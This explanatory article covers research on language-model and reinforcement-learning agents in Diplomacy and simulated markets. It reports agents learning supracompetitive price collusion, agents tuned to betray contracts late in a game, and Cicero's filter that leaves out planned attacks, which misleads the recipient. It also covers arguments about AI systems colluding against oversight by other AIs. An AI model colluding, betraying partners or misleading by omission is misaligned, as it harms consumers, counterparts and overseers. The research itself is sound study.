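# Alliances, betrayal and price collusion among language-model agents in strategy and market games

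## The question, the games and the terms

A large language model is a program that learned to produce text by predicting text that people had written. In recent years, researchers have had these models play strategy games against each other, such as the board game Diplomacy, bargaining and voting games, and simulated markets in which each model runs a shop. In many of these experiments, the models form alliances and later break them, or keep prices higher than competition would, as people do in politics and cartels.

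Why language models form alliances, betray partners and collude on prices is an open question. Forming coalitions and breaking promises may be tendencies that humans evolved by living in tribes, and a machine could lack them altogether. Models may instead copy these habits from human text, or they may do what any capable player does when it is advantageous. Some of the behaviour may also occur because the experimenter told the models to do it. The cause matters for reducing the behaviour, because different training data will not stop conduct that the incentives reward, and rewritten instructions may not do much to change a habit learned from human text.

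### The debate before the experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) that political instincts are a product of evolution and are too intricate to appear in an AI's source code by accident. In his account, tribal politics helped decide who got food and mates for millions of years, so people evolved emotions that detect exploitation, resent low rank and look for a chance to replace the chief. He thought even self-flattery has a political use. Among four equally able candidates for chief, the one who honestly believes he is better than the rest does best, because the tribe has evolved to catch liars and he is not lying.

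But Yudkowsky did not extend the argument to alliances. He expected any sufficiently intelligent mind, even one whose only goal was to build a 200-foot cheesecake, to discover that it has a reason to stay on good terms with others as long as they have something it wants or can hurt it. Such a machine would ally with its rough equals, but it would not develop on its own any feeling of loyalty that lasted after the alliance stopped being useful.

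The machine he had in mind started with no human habits. He allowed for an exception in a footnote. If someone punched a fairly stupid AI, it might punch back because it had retrieved that response from human literature, though it might equally burst into tears and accuse the attacker of not loving it. The footnote is closer than the main text to how developers build language models today.

Developers build language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it towards the answers they want, for instance by reinforcing helpful and accurate replies. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, because predicting a story or a forum quarrel requires some grasp of what the people in it want. In one of their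 examples, a model that has only been pretrained completes a passage in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it too. In the model's completion, David gives her a lukewarm reference. On this view, post-training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant.

Some of the evidence is anecdotal. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie. When researchers began another Claude model's private reasoning with words about a secret goal, the model continued with making paperclips, a standard goal in stories about AI takeover that nothing in its post-training would plausibly have rewarded. Slips like these show where the character's voice comes from, but not where its strategy in a game would come from. Marks and colleagues also cite firmer evidence from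 inside the network. When researchers artificially activate the internal patterns that occur when a model reads about secretive people, the Assistant becomes secretive. However, *The persona selection model*, a summary of this work by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, warns that longer and heavier post-training may make models less like characters from human text, and that post-training had already grown substantially during 2025.

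Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, apply the same idea to threats, blackmail and deception. They argue that models absorb the record of human contracts, conflicts and coercion, then generalise from it in situations with extreme differences in power or information, and that this requires no malign purpose.

In a talk published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that competition among many agents produces cooperation, because groups beat lone individuals, and that a group lasts only if it punishes members who cheat. In humans, anger serves this purpose, and a society of competing machines might well develop something equivalent, with or without human examples to learn from. His forecast depends on the agents having roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, memory of past dealings,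 a way to talk, and too little computing power to work out afresh each time whether cheating would benefit them. Machines might not meet several of these conditions. If they could read each other's internal states, deception might become impossible, and much of what we recognise as politics might disappear with it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the talk accepted that machines might show analogues of trust and coalitions, but saw no good reason to be confident that humans would be included.

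This disagreement matters in practice because some proposals for AI safety rely on AI systems to check each other. Yudkowsky has warned against hoping to do safely with two AIs what nobody knows how to do safely with one. Paul Christiano's *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015) quotes the warning, reconstructs the worry behind it and disputes it. In his illustration, two agents can each steal a cookie every day. A successful theft is worth 1 to the thief. If the other agent interferes, the thief loses 2 and the other agent gains 1. If the agents meet only once, interfering is always the better choice, so no theft should succeed. If they meet every day, each can let the other steal as long as the other does the same, and the thefts succeed.

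Christiano was not convinced that trained systems would behave this way. Developers train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments, each improving the network's output on the case at hand. Under idealised assumptions, a network scored on each action will stop the theft whenever it can, even if ignoring it would have earned it a favour later. Collusion needs training that rewards long-term results. So a claim that politics emerges from training is incomplete without a description of what the training rewarded.

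Eric Drexler reached a similar conclusion by considering how to design AI systems, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He argues that collusion is easy among a few similar agents that communicate freely, meet repeatedly and see each other's moves, but hard among many dissimilar agents with opposed roles, narrow communication channels and one decision each. Engineers can choose to build the hard case. The usual reply is that systems much cleverer than their designers will find a way to cooperate that the designers missed, if they would all gain by it. Neither side has a proof. Most experiments with language models resemble Drexler's easy case, with a handful of players, often copies of one model, that meet round after round. They are therefore decent evidence about collusion under favourable conditions, but weak evidence about systems designed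 to prevent it.

### Inherited, emergent and instructed conduct

Inherited conduct is behaviour that a model shows because its training data records people behaving that way. It should change with the wording of the game, since a model that imitates people will imitate different people if the same payoffs are described as a war between great powers or as a choice among numbered options. It should also resemble human custom, including customs that earn nothing in the game. But resemblance alone is weak evidence of inheritance. If Millidge is right that many human values are condensed game theory, a model that calculates its best move will often choose the same move as one that imitates people.

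Emergent conduct arises because the game or the training rewards it, with no human example needed. The cleanest test is to train an agent by trial and error, without any human text, and see whether it does the same thing. Emergent conduct should also follow the payoffs, so that betrayal becomes rarer when it earns less. This second test is weaker for a language model, because people respond to payoffs too and have written about it at length. The first test is also limited, because it can show that incentives are enough to produce the behaviour, but not that they did produce it in a model also trained on human text.

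Instructed conduct is conduct that the prompt (the text a model receives before it answers) or the rules of the game ask for or clearly allow. It should disappear when the prompt changes. But inherited conduct also changes with the prompt, so it matters exactly what the experimenter changed. If models stop lying when the phrase "win at any cost" is removed, the lying was probably instructed. If they stop when the great powers are renamed players A to G and the task stays the same, it was more likely inherited.

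One act can have several causes. In 2025 the media company Every ran games of Diplomacy between models, and in one of them DeepSeek's R1 told a rival, "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." In Every's *AI Diplomacy*, the game's builder describes the aggression as unprompted. The phrasing surely owes something to war stories, but a threat can also be useful in a game about conquering Europe. The message alone isn't enough to separate these causes. That requires rerunning the game and changing the wording, the payoffs or the training one at a time.

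### The rules of Diplomacy

Diplomacy puts seven powers on a map of Europe in 1901: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 34 provinces that are supply centres, and the first power to own 18 of them wins. Russia begins with four and the others with three each, which leaves twelve unclaimed. Every power can grow at first by taking unclaimed centres, but once those are gone, a power can gain a centre only by taking it from another.

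Each turn, the players first negotiate through private messages or public announcements. Then they write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet can also convoy an army across water. The game uses no dice. Every unit has a strength of 1, each valid support adds 1, and the greater strength wins.

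The game is political because one power's unit can support another's. Suppose an Italian army in Venice attacks an Austrian fleet in Trieste. The attack is 1 against 1, so it fails. If a Turkish army in Serbia supports the attack, it is 2 against 1 and Italy takes Trieste. Turkey may promise that support during the negotiation and then order its army to do something else. No rule binds a player to a promise, and Italy finds out only when the orders are revealed.

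Betrayal here means breaking a promise made to another player, even if the promise was sincere. Deception means sending a message intended to make another player believe something false. A player who makes a sincere promise, then changes its mind and breaks it, has betrayed without deceiving. In Diplomacy, only one power can own the 18 of 34 centres needed to win, so two allies who both play to win must eventually become opponents, and the rules don't penalise the one who attacks first. An instruction to win at Diplomacy therefore already permits a good deal of betrayal, even if the prompt never uses the word. Researchers call the version with messages full-press Diplomacy. In the no-press version, players can't send messages and can signal only through their moves.

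### How a language model becomes a player

A language model takes in text and returns text, with no game board and no memory of its own between requests. The harness is the software that supplies both, shows the model the state of the game, passes on its messages and carries out its moves. Earlier Diplomacy programs, such as Meta's Cicero, needed special training for the game. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a harness that lets ordinary models play without that training.

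Each turn, their software describes the map in text, including the owner of every centre, the nearest enemy units and the results of earlier orders. It adds a list of all legal orders and a private diary that serves as the model's memory. The model replies with messages and then with orders in a standard notation, such as "A Par-Pic" for an army moving from Paris to Picardy. If a reply is late or unreadable, the software tries again and then uses a default, which for a unit is to stay where it is. Even so, when Duffy and colleagues compared models, the game engine rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of their orders. Some apparent betrayals could therefore be mistakes in which the model promised support but wrote the order incorrectly.

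The harness can also add political framing to the game. This one records how each power regards every other on a five-step scale from Enemy to Ally. A model that reads this record is given the language of alliance before it writes anything, so its later talk of allies is not a discovery. The instructions matter at least as much. Under the original prompt, Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, told its units to stay put in 58.9 per cent of its orders. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt three times, and the final version told the model its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". With the same game and model, the share fell to 24.1 per cent. Someone who saw only the results from the final prompt might have concluded that Mistral-Small is aggressive by nature.

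### A market with two sellers

Pricing experiments use a simpler game. In the basic version, two sellers offer similar products. Each round, both set a price without knowing the other's, the software computes how much each one sells, and both see the result before the next round. A model acting as a seller receives a table of past prices and profits and returns its next price.

In an invented example, two sellers compete, and each item costs its seller 2 dollars. A seller that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells 14 − 2*p* + *r* items, so its profit is (*p* − 2)(14 − 2*p* + *r*). For any given *r*, that profit is largest at *p* = (18 + *r*)/4.

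| Seller A charges | Seller B charges | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.00 | $6.00 | $32.00 | $32.00 |
| $8.00 | $8.00 | $36.00 | $36.00 |
| $6.50 | $8.00 | $40.50 | $27.00 |

When both sellers charge 6 dollars, the competitive or Bertrand-Nash price, neither can gain in a single round by changing only its own price. Their joint profit is highest when both charge 8 dollars, the monopoly price. But a seller whose rival charges 8 dollars earns the most in that round by cutting its own price to 6.50. As in the cookie problem, both gain from mutual restraint, but each can gain more for one round by breaking it. When the rounds repeat, the prospect of a price war can keep both from cutting.

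Any price above 6 dollars in this market is supracompetitive, whatever its cause. Two sellers can reach such a price through incompetence, before they have worked out their best replies. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without communicating, because each expects the other to punish a cut. In explicit collusion, they agree on prices or market shares in messages. A price of 7.50 dollars could arise in any of these ways, so an experimenter who wants to distinguish tacit collusion from incompetence has to force one seller to cut its price and watch how the other responds.

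## What incentives alone produce, in theory and in agents trained without human text

The competitive price is a stable outcome for the two sellers in that market because neither gains by being the only one to leave it. Some games have no stable outcome. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla must divide 100 coins by majority vote, and each cares only about getting as many as possible. Anna and Ben agree to take 50 each. Carla, who would get nothing, offers Ben 60 to vote with her instead and keeps 40 for herself. That leaves Anna with nothing, so she offers Carla an even split. Now Ben has nothing, and he can start again with an offer to either of them.

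The same thing happens to every possible split. Any two players can vote themselves all 100 coins, so a split is safe only if every pair already holds 100 between them. Adding up the three pairs gives 300 coins, but that counts each player twice, so the three would need 150 coins in total and there are only 100. Game theorists call the set of outcomes that no group could improve on by acting together the core, and in this game the core is empty.

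Preferring 60 coins to 50 is reason enough for Ben to desert Anna, even without ambition or a grudge. But the same preference can keep him with her if he thinks a step further and sees that, as soon as he leaves, Anna can outbid him for Carla's vote and he may end up with nothing. He might sensibly keep his 50, and an outsider would have trouble telling his caution from loyalty.

How often coalitions break depends on the rules. If players vote only once or can sign an enforceable contract, the first coalition survives. Diplomacy is closer to a game with unstable coalitions, because promises aren't binding and players renegotiate every turn. But the map makes switching sides slower, since a power still has to move its units into place, and its former ally may be next door.

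### How a threat can hold prices up

Both sellers would like to keep their arrangement, but each is tempted to break it. The invented market with prices of 6 and 8 dollars shows the temptation. The market from the best-known experiment on pricing algorithms, by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, can show how much patience it takes to resist. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, later gave language models the same market, with sales multiplied by 100 to make the numbers look more natural.

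Each of the two products has a quality of 2 and costs 1 to make. Buyers weigh quality against price and can also buy nothing. A differentiation parameter of 0.25 sets how readily they switch; the closer it is to zero, the more of the market goes to the cheaper seller. Write *w*(*p*) for exp((2 − *p*)/0.25), which measures how attractive a product is at price *p*. A seller that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* then sells

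100 × *w*(*p*) / (*w*(*p*) + *w*(*r*) + 1)

units, and earns *p* − 1 on each. The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing. Economists call this logit demand. It has no neat solution on paper, but a computer finds the important prices quickly.

| Situation | Price | Units sold | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each seller, when both charge the competitive price | 1.473 | 47.1 | 22.29 |
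| Each seller, when both charge the monopoly price | 1.925 | 36.5 | 33.75 |
| A seller that undercuts the monopoly price as profitably as it can | 1.662 | 62.2 | 41.17 |
| Its rival, still at the monopoly price | 1.925 | 21.7 | 20.08 |

Now suppose the sellers meet every round with no fixed end, and each follows a grim-trigger strategy, charging the monopoly price as long as both have always done so and the competitive price forever after any departure. Let δ be the discount factor, so that a profit of 1 in the next round is worth δ now. A seller that keeps to the arrangement earns 33.75 every round, which is worth 33.75/(1 − δ) in total. A seller that cuts its price earns 41.17 once and 22.29 in every later round, which is worth 41.17 + 22.29δ/(1 − δ).

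Keeping to the arrangement is at least as good when

33.75 ≥ 41.17(1 − δ) + 22.29δ,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (41.17 − 33.75)/(41.17 − 22.29) ≈ 0.39.

With a discount factor of 0.95, the arrangement is worth 675 and the price cut only about 465. With a discount factor of 0.3, the price cut is worth more, at about 50.7 compared with 48.2. The arrangement lasts only if both sellers value it more than the price cut, so one impatient seller is enough to end it. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, build a similar model and reach the same conclusion about unequal patience.

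The threat is also believable because once each seller expects the other to charge the competitive price, neither can earn more at a different price. Carrying out the punishment therefore requires no anger or self-sacrifice.

The threat of punishment only works if there are later rounds in which to punish. If both sellers know that round 100 is the last, nobody can punish a price cut in that round, so both will cut. Then nothing they do in round 99 can affect round 100, so they will cut in round 99 too, and so on back to the first round. Real players rarely follow this logic all the way back, but its first step matters in any game with an end, because promises are least reliable when little of the game is left.

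### What the folk theorem leaves open

The pricing result is a case of the folk theorem, a much broader result in game theory. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a general version in 1986. Roughly, if players are patient enough and play the same game indefinitely, they can sustain almost any pattern of average payoffs that the game makes possible, provided each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold it to. Each player sticks to the pattern because leaving it would bring a punishment that outweighs the gain.

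So self-interest is enough to sustain a cartel, but the theorem does not predict which sustainable outcome will occur. In the logit market, a grim-trigger arrangement at a price of 1.70 needs a discount factor of only about 0.17, and charging the competitive price every round is stable however patient the sellers are. Two patient sellers could therefore settle at the competitive price, the monopoly price or many prices in between. The theorem does not explain how two sellers who cannot talk would arrive at the same price, so that has to be studied by simulating them.

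### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues did this with Q-learning, an algorithm that starts with no information about markets. Each seller chose among 15 prices, from 1.43, just below the competitive price, to 1.97, just above the monopoly price. It stored only the two prices from the previous round, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For each situation, it kept an estimate of the long-run value of charging each of the 15 prices, or 3,375 estimates in all.

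After every round, the algorithm revises one estimate. It adds the profit just earned to 0.95 times the best estimate for the new situation, then moves the old estimate 15 per cent of the way towards that total. For example, suppose the old estimate is 500, the seller earns 34, and the best estimate in the new situation is 520. The total is 34 + 0.95 × 520 = 528, so the estimate rises from 500 to 504.2. A low price can earn a high profit at once, but its estimate falls if it regularly leads to situations with poor prospects.

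The sellers choose prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the price with the highest estimate. In the main experiment, they still pick at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 rounds, and about 2 per cent of the time after a million. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions and treated a session as finished once neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

They measured the result as a profit gain, which is 0 per cent when sellers earn the competitive profit and 100 per cent when they earn the monopoly profit. The gain averaged 85 per cent, so each seller earned about 32 per round in the units of the table above, compared with about 22 under competition. It stayed between 70 and 90 per cent when the researchers varied how fast the sellers learned and how long they experimented. It fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

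To rule out incompetence, Calvano and colleagues checked whether the sellers would compete when collusion made no sense. Sellers with no memory, which cannot punish anyone, made only modest gains. Sellers with a discount factor of 0.35, just below the grim-trigger threshold, gained 16 per cent. Even that figure overstates the collusion, because rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available price can by itself produce a gain of nearly 12 per cent. Contrary to this pattern, the gain rose slightly when the discount factor fell further, which they attributed to a side effect on the speed of learning.

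Then they forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. In a typical case, both sellers had settled at about 1.78. After the forced cut, the rival dropped to about 1.54, and in most cases the price war ended after five to seven rounds. The cut reduced the first seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. None of the sellers had learned a grim trigger, which punishes a price cut forever. That makes sense, because sellers using it would have been stuck in a price war after the first random experiment.

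Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had learned to reward and punish each other. After a small forced price cut, both sellers priced even lower in the next round before raising their prices again. The researchers took this further drop as additional evidence of punishment, because prices that were simply drifting back to their usual level shouldn't fall further first.

### Whether the sellers had learned a threat

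Critics accept that prices were high but dispute the explanation. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Abada and Lambin (2023) attribute the high prices to imperfect exploration, meaning that the algorithms never tried enough price cuts, in enough situations, to discover which were profitable. Economists in this debate call collusion spurious when the algorithms have failed to find a profitable undercut, and genuine when rewards and punishments keep the price high.

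According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined how Q-learning works and found no immediate reason to expect it to collude easily. They and other co-authors also showed that the drop and recovery in prices after a forced cut can come from strategies that are neither stable nor a punishment scheme. Asker and colleagues found that sellers that gave no weight to future profits priced competitively once the algorithm also updated its estimates for prices it had not chosen, so in that case at least, the high prices came from incomplete learning.

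Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) ran the most thorough test so far in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market, then switched off the learning and examined the strategies that remained. As in the original result, when one seller was forced to cut its price, its rival lowered its own. This happened in 1,013 pairs, and prices later returned to their old pattern in 98 per cent.

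But the rival also lowered its price when the researchers forced the first seller to raise its own. In 960 pairs, raising the price to the monopoly level led to the same drop and recovery as an undercut. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge, this doesn't refute the punishment account, because sellers following a strict rule can punish any departure from the agreed price. Still, a cartel would seem to have little reason to punish a price increase.

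In 914 of the pairs, the two strategies together led back to the same prices from all 225 situations. These sellers would have returned to high prices after any disturbance, so their recovery is little evidence of forgiveness. Even pairs with random numbers in place of learned estimates returned to their starting prices 70 per cent of the time, though more slowly.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also put each trained seller against a grim-trigger opponent that began by cooperating. If the sellers had learned to avoid punishment, they should have kept the high price, but 77 per cent undercut the opponent within four rounds and set off the permanent price war. A seller limited to 225 situations can follow a punishment rule, since the researchers wrote two by hand and both worked.

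Finally, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed the most profitable plan against each seller's actual partner, allowing any number of price changes. It earned 17.5 per cent more on average than the seller's learned strategy. This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found that about half of their sessions were stable and that sellers lost only 0.2 per cent on average by not responding perfectly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the 0.2 per cent figure measures the gain from changing one price and then returning to the old strategy, while their own covers whole plans. Training length also explains some of the gap. When they trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the available gain was 10.4 per cent, though this is a small sample.

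Given this criticism, the price-cut experiment is much weaker evidence of a learned threat than it looked. However, a single-round undercut was still unprofitable in 92 per cent of the new pairs, so the sellers' reactions do deter the simplest kind of cheating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also used only one discount factor, 0.95, so their results don't explain why short-sighted sellers earned so much less. The evidence fits a habit of high pricing that two sellers fell into together and that neither explored enough to break, and it would be too strong to call this a pure accident or a working cartel.

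High prices also depended on the sellers having trained together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers from different training runs, a price index, with 0 for the competitive price and 1 for the monopoly price, fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar drop among sellers that were still learning. Those sellers' profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent after they changed partners, then partly recovered as they learned again.

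Whichever explanation is right, the sellers reached high prices without reading about cartels or seeing examples of human pricing. The researchers chose the market, how much the sellers remembered, how much they valued future profits, and the list of allowed prices, most of which were above the competitive level. They also chose the algorithm, Q-learning, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, finds little evidence that firms widely use it to set prices. The experiment doesn't show how often high prices would emerge without human examples.

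### Agents that break agreements

These sellers had no way to make or break promises. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied promises directly in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*. Before each turn, two of their agents could agree on a contract, written in a fixed format rather than ordinary language. In one version, they agreed to a peace contract, under which neither would attack the other that turn. In the other, the contract listed the exact orders that both would give.

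To choose a contract, an agent simulated the next turn under various deals and looked for one that improved both sides' chances of winning. When the software enforced the contracts, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical agents that could not, and this advantage came entirely from better-coordinated moves.

The researchers then stopped enforcing the contracts and added agents that broke them. The simplest kind accepted a deal and then ignored it when choosing its orders. This is betrayal but hardly deception, because the agent has no plan to break the deal when it accepts it. A more sophisticated kind assumed that its partner would keep the deal and looked for the best way to exploit that. It won two to three times as often as the agents that kept their deals.

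The result changed when agents punished betrayal. Some refused all further deals with a player that had betrayed them. Others, which Kramár and colleagues call sanctioning agents, went further and chose moves to maximise their own chance of winning minus the betrayer's. When most of the players were sanctioning agents, the calculating betrayers won less often than the sanctioning agents did.

The last agent in the study kept every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one rose above a threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate fell below a second. The researchers tuned both thresholds to win as many games as possible against six sanctioning agents. The tuned agent kept 99.8 per cent of its peace contracts and 99.7 per cent of its contracts with exact orders. In games where it broke a contract, it did so on average at turn 82 of 101 with peace contracts and turn 93 of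 110 with exact orders. It won about 53 per cent of those games. Its overall advantage over the sanctioning agents was tiny, at 1.7 per cent more wins with peace contracts and 1.0 per cent more with exact orders.

The reasoning is the same as for a price war, except that this game ends. A betrayer gives up future cooperation and invites retaliation, and both matter less when few turns remain and the victims are weak. Human Diplomacy players sometimes do the same, keeping their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game. Kramár and colleagues suggest that the similarity may come from the game itself, because late betrayal is an effective way to win it.

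But humans still influenced their agents. The networks that chose moves and judged positions first learned to imitate human games, then improved through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program towards whatever earns more reward. The researchers also designed the punishments, and tuning set only the two thresholds. The study is therefore good evidence that incentives can determine when an agent betrays, but much weaker evidence that agents would start punishing betrayal on their own.

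There is some reason to doubt that these agents would punish betrayers, since punishing uses up moves that could have helped them win. Kramár and colleagues found that a group of sanctioning agents was only close to stable, because an agent might do slightly better by leaving the punishing to others. Millidge's account of anger implies that it could lead people to punish anyway, but nothing in these agents' goal of winning would.

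### Diplomacy without human games

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, to play the version of Diplomacy without messages through self-play alone, with no human games. One of its neural networks estimates how well each power is doing, and another proposes moves. Each turn, DORA searches among the proposed moves for a combination of strategies in which no power could do better by changing only its own, then trains both networks on the result. A player can have more than 10^20 possible moves in a turn, so trying moves at random rarely finds a good one. DORA instead takes promising moves and changes the orders of a few neighbouring units.

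DORA beat top human players in a two-player version, France against Austria, averaging 87 per cent over 26 games, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck. The results were different in the seven-player game, where Bakhtin and colleagues placed one agent among six copies of another. An equally good agent would score about 14.3 per cent. In the table below, SearchBot is an earlier agent built from human games. The human-started agent began with networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play.

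| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

In the last two rows, both agents were trained by the same method, with only the random numbers changed, yet each did badly among copies of the other. A difference in skill can't explain this, because each agent would have to be worse than the other.

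Bakhtin and colleagues offer a better explanation. When two powers want to attack a third, one must attack and the other support, and a support order works only if it matches the attack exactly. Either power can take either role, as long as both expect the same arrangement. Each training run appears to have settled on its own conventions, and a newcomer with different ones cannot coordinate with the other players. The pricing algorithms had the same trouble with unfamiliar partners.

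Of the three, DORA best isolates the effect of incentives, because it learned only from the rules, the scoring and its own games. But it played without messages, so it could not make or break promises, and Bakhtin and colleagues did not count its alliances. Kramár and colleagues' agents did make and break promises, but they had learned from human games. Neither study therefore shows an agent learning to break promises without human data, although the theory gives good reason to expect that one could.

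The mismatch between runs also gives a way to look for behavior inherited from human text. Incentives can explain why a player seeks an ally, but they often don't determine which of several equally good ways to cooperate it will use. If a language model cooperates the way people usually do, when another way would have served it just as well, human text is the likely source.

Such inheritance is useful for an agent that has to play with people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), a follow-up to DORA, reintroduced human games. Its agent started self-play from a policy that imitated human players, and a fixed copy of that policy pulled its moves towards human play throughout training.

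## Cicero, a Diplomacy system trained on human games

Meta's researchers then applied the same idea to full-press Diplomacy, the version with messages, and built Cicero. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented it as the first AI to reach human level in the full game. Cicero joins a language model that writes messages to a separate program that plans moves. General-purpose models now play full-press Diplomacy without special training, so Cicero's engineering is outdated. But it is still the clearest case of a player built from human records, because its makers described in detail what it learned from people and what they added.

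### Learning to write like a human player

Meta obtained records of 125,261 games that people had played on webDiplomacy.net. Of these, 40,408 included messages, about 12.9 million in all. The researchers took a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, already trained on internet text, and trained it further to predict each message that one player sent to another. Its input included the board, recent orders, the sender's conversations with all six other players and a rating of the sender's skill. During play, they set the rating to the top level so that the model would imitate the better players.

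A model trained only in this way writes messages that a good player might write, whether or not they fit the moves the model is about to make. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore added an input called an intent, which consists of the orders that the sender and the recipient are expected to give. The human games weren't labeled with intents, and the players' final orders were a poor substitute because a player might have lied in the message or changed plans after sending it.

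So the researchers trained a second model to infer the orders from the conversation. They left out the 5 per cent of turns in which a player seemed most likely to have lied, judging by how likely an accusation of lying was at the start of the next turn. When labelling a message, they also added invented replies in which both players confirmed their orders, so that the label would match what the message said. The labels matched the messages 97 per cent of the time on a small hand-labelled test.

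Much of Cicero's honesty depends on this step. Suppose a human player promised to stay out of Belgium and then invaded it. The promise would be labeled with a plan to stay out of Belgium, so the lie would remain in the training data but would no longer be paired with the plan to invade. When Cicero later planned to invade Belgium, it would tend to write what people write when they are open about an invasion, or to talk about something else.

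### Balancing human play against winning

During a game, the intents came from the planner. It began with a prediction of what people would do, given the board and the conversation, and then shifted that prediction towards moves with a higher expected score. If *h* is the probability that a human player would choose a move and *v* is the move's expected score, the planner gives the move a probability proportional to

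*h* × exp(*v*/λ).

The number λ sets how closely the planner keeps to human play. In an invented example, people keep the peace 80 per cent of the time and attack 20 per cent, and the expected scores are 0.20 for peace and 0.25 for attack. The probability of an attack rises to about 23 per cent with λ at 0.3 and to about 97 per cent with λ at 0.01. Cicero used a range of λ values from 0.001 to 0.3 to predict the other players, since some people play by habit and others calculate.

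The expected scores came from self-play that stayed close to human play, as in the no-press follow-up to DORA, so human games influenced even the part of Cicero that searched for winning moves.

Imitation alone would have made Cicero easy to fool. In one test position, a purely imitative model playing England gave a probability of about 94 per cent to convoying an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave Belgium a probability of 85 per cent. Players rarely thank each other for agreements they haven't made, so the model had learned that such thanks usually come before the move. Cicero's planner corrected this by checking whether the move was good for England.

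Cicero chose the orders with the highest value of *v* + 0.003 × ln(*h*), where *v* is its expected share of the final score and *h* is the probability that a person who had said the same things would give those orders. The second term penalises moves that don't fit the conversation. Suppose Cicero has promised peace, and *h* is 0.8 for keeping the peace and 0.02 for attacking. Attacking then scores 0.003 × ln(40), or about 0.011, lower on the second term, so Cicero attacks if attacking raises its expected share of the final score by more than about 1.1 percentage points. An average player's share is 14.3 per cent, so this is a fairly small penalty for breaking a promise.

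Cicero also recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message, and it submitted the last plan before the deadline as its orders. In one example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England accepts, Cicero withdraws its fleet. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90 per cent chance of an English attack and attacks Edinburgh instead. The truce offer matched Cicero's plan when Cicero sent it, but later plans did not have to honour it.

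The planner also evaluated messages only by their effect on the current turn, so it did not estimate how a broken promise would damage a relationship later. Cicero therefore lacked the explicit calculation of future retaliation that kept Kramár and colleagues' tuned agent loyal until late in the game.

### The message filters

The dialogue model wrote candidate messages, which had to pass several filters before Cicero could send them. Sixteen classifiers screened for nonsense, such as references to moves that had never happened, and rejected about 53 per cent of the candidates in live games. Another filter screened for messages that made Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. In a test, it caught 65 per cent of the messages that contradicted the plan but also discarded 24 per cent of the others.

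Another filter addressed the main drawback of honesty, which is that describing an attack warns the victim. In sensitive situations, Cicero wrote eight messages, estimated how the recipient would react to each, and discarded the three that were worst for its own plans. This encouraged Cicero not to mention hostile moves, and a friendly message that omits a planned attack can mislead the recipient as much as a lie. The filter also would not remove a false message that passed the contradiction check and happened to help Cicero.

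### The online league

Between August and October 2022, Meta entered Cicero in an online league without telling the other players that one of them was a program. Cicero played 40 games against 82 people and sent about 130 messages per game. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. Each game stopped at the end of the in-game year 1908, and each player's score was proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held.

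Cicero's average score was 25.8 per cent, and its opponents' was 12.4 per cent. The seven scores in a game add up to 100 per cent, so the second figure follows from the first. Cicero ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league. No player wrote anything during the games to suggest they had recognised it as a program, although one mentioned a suspicion afterwards.

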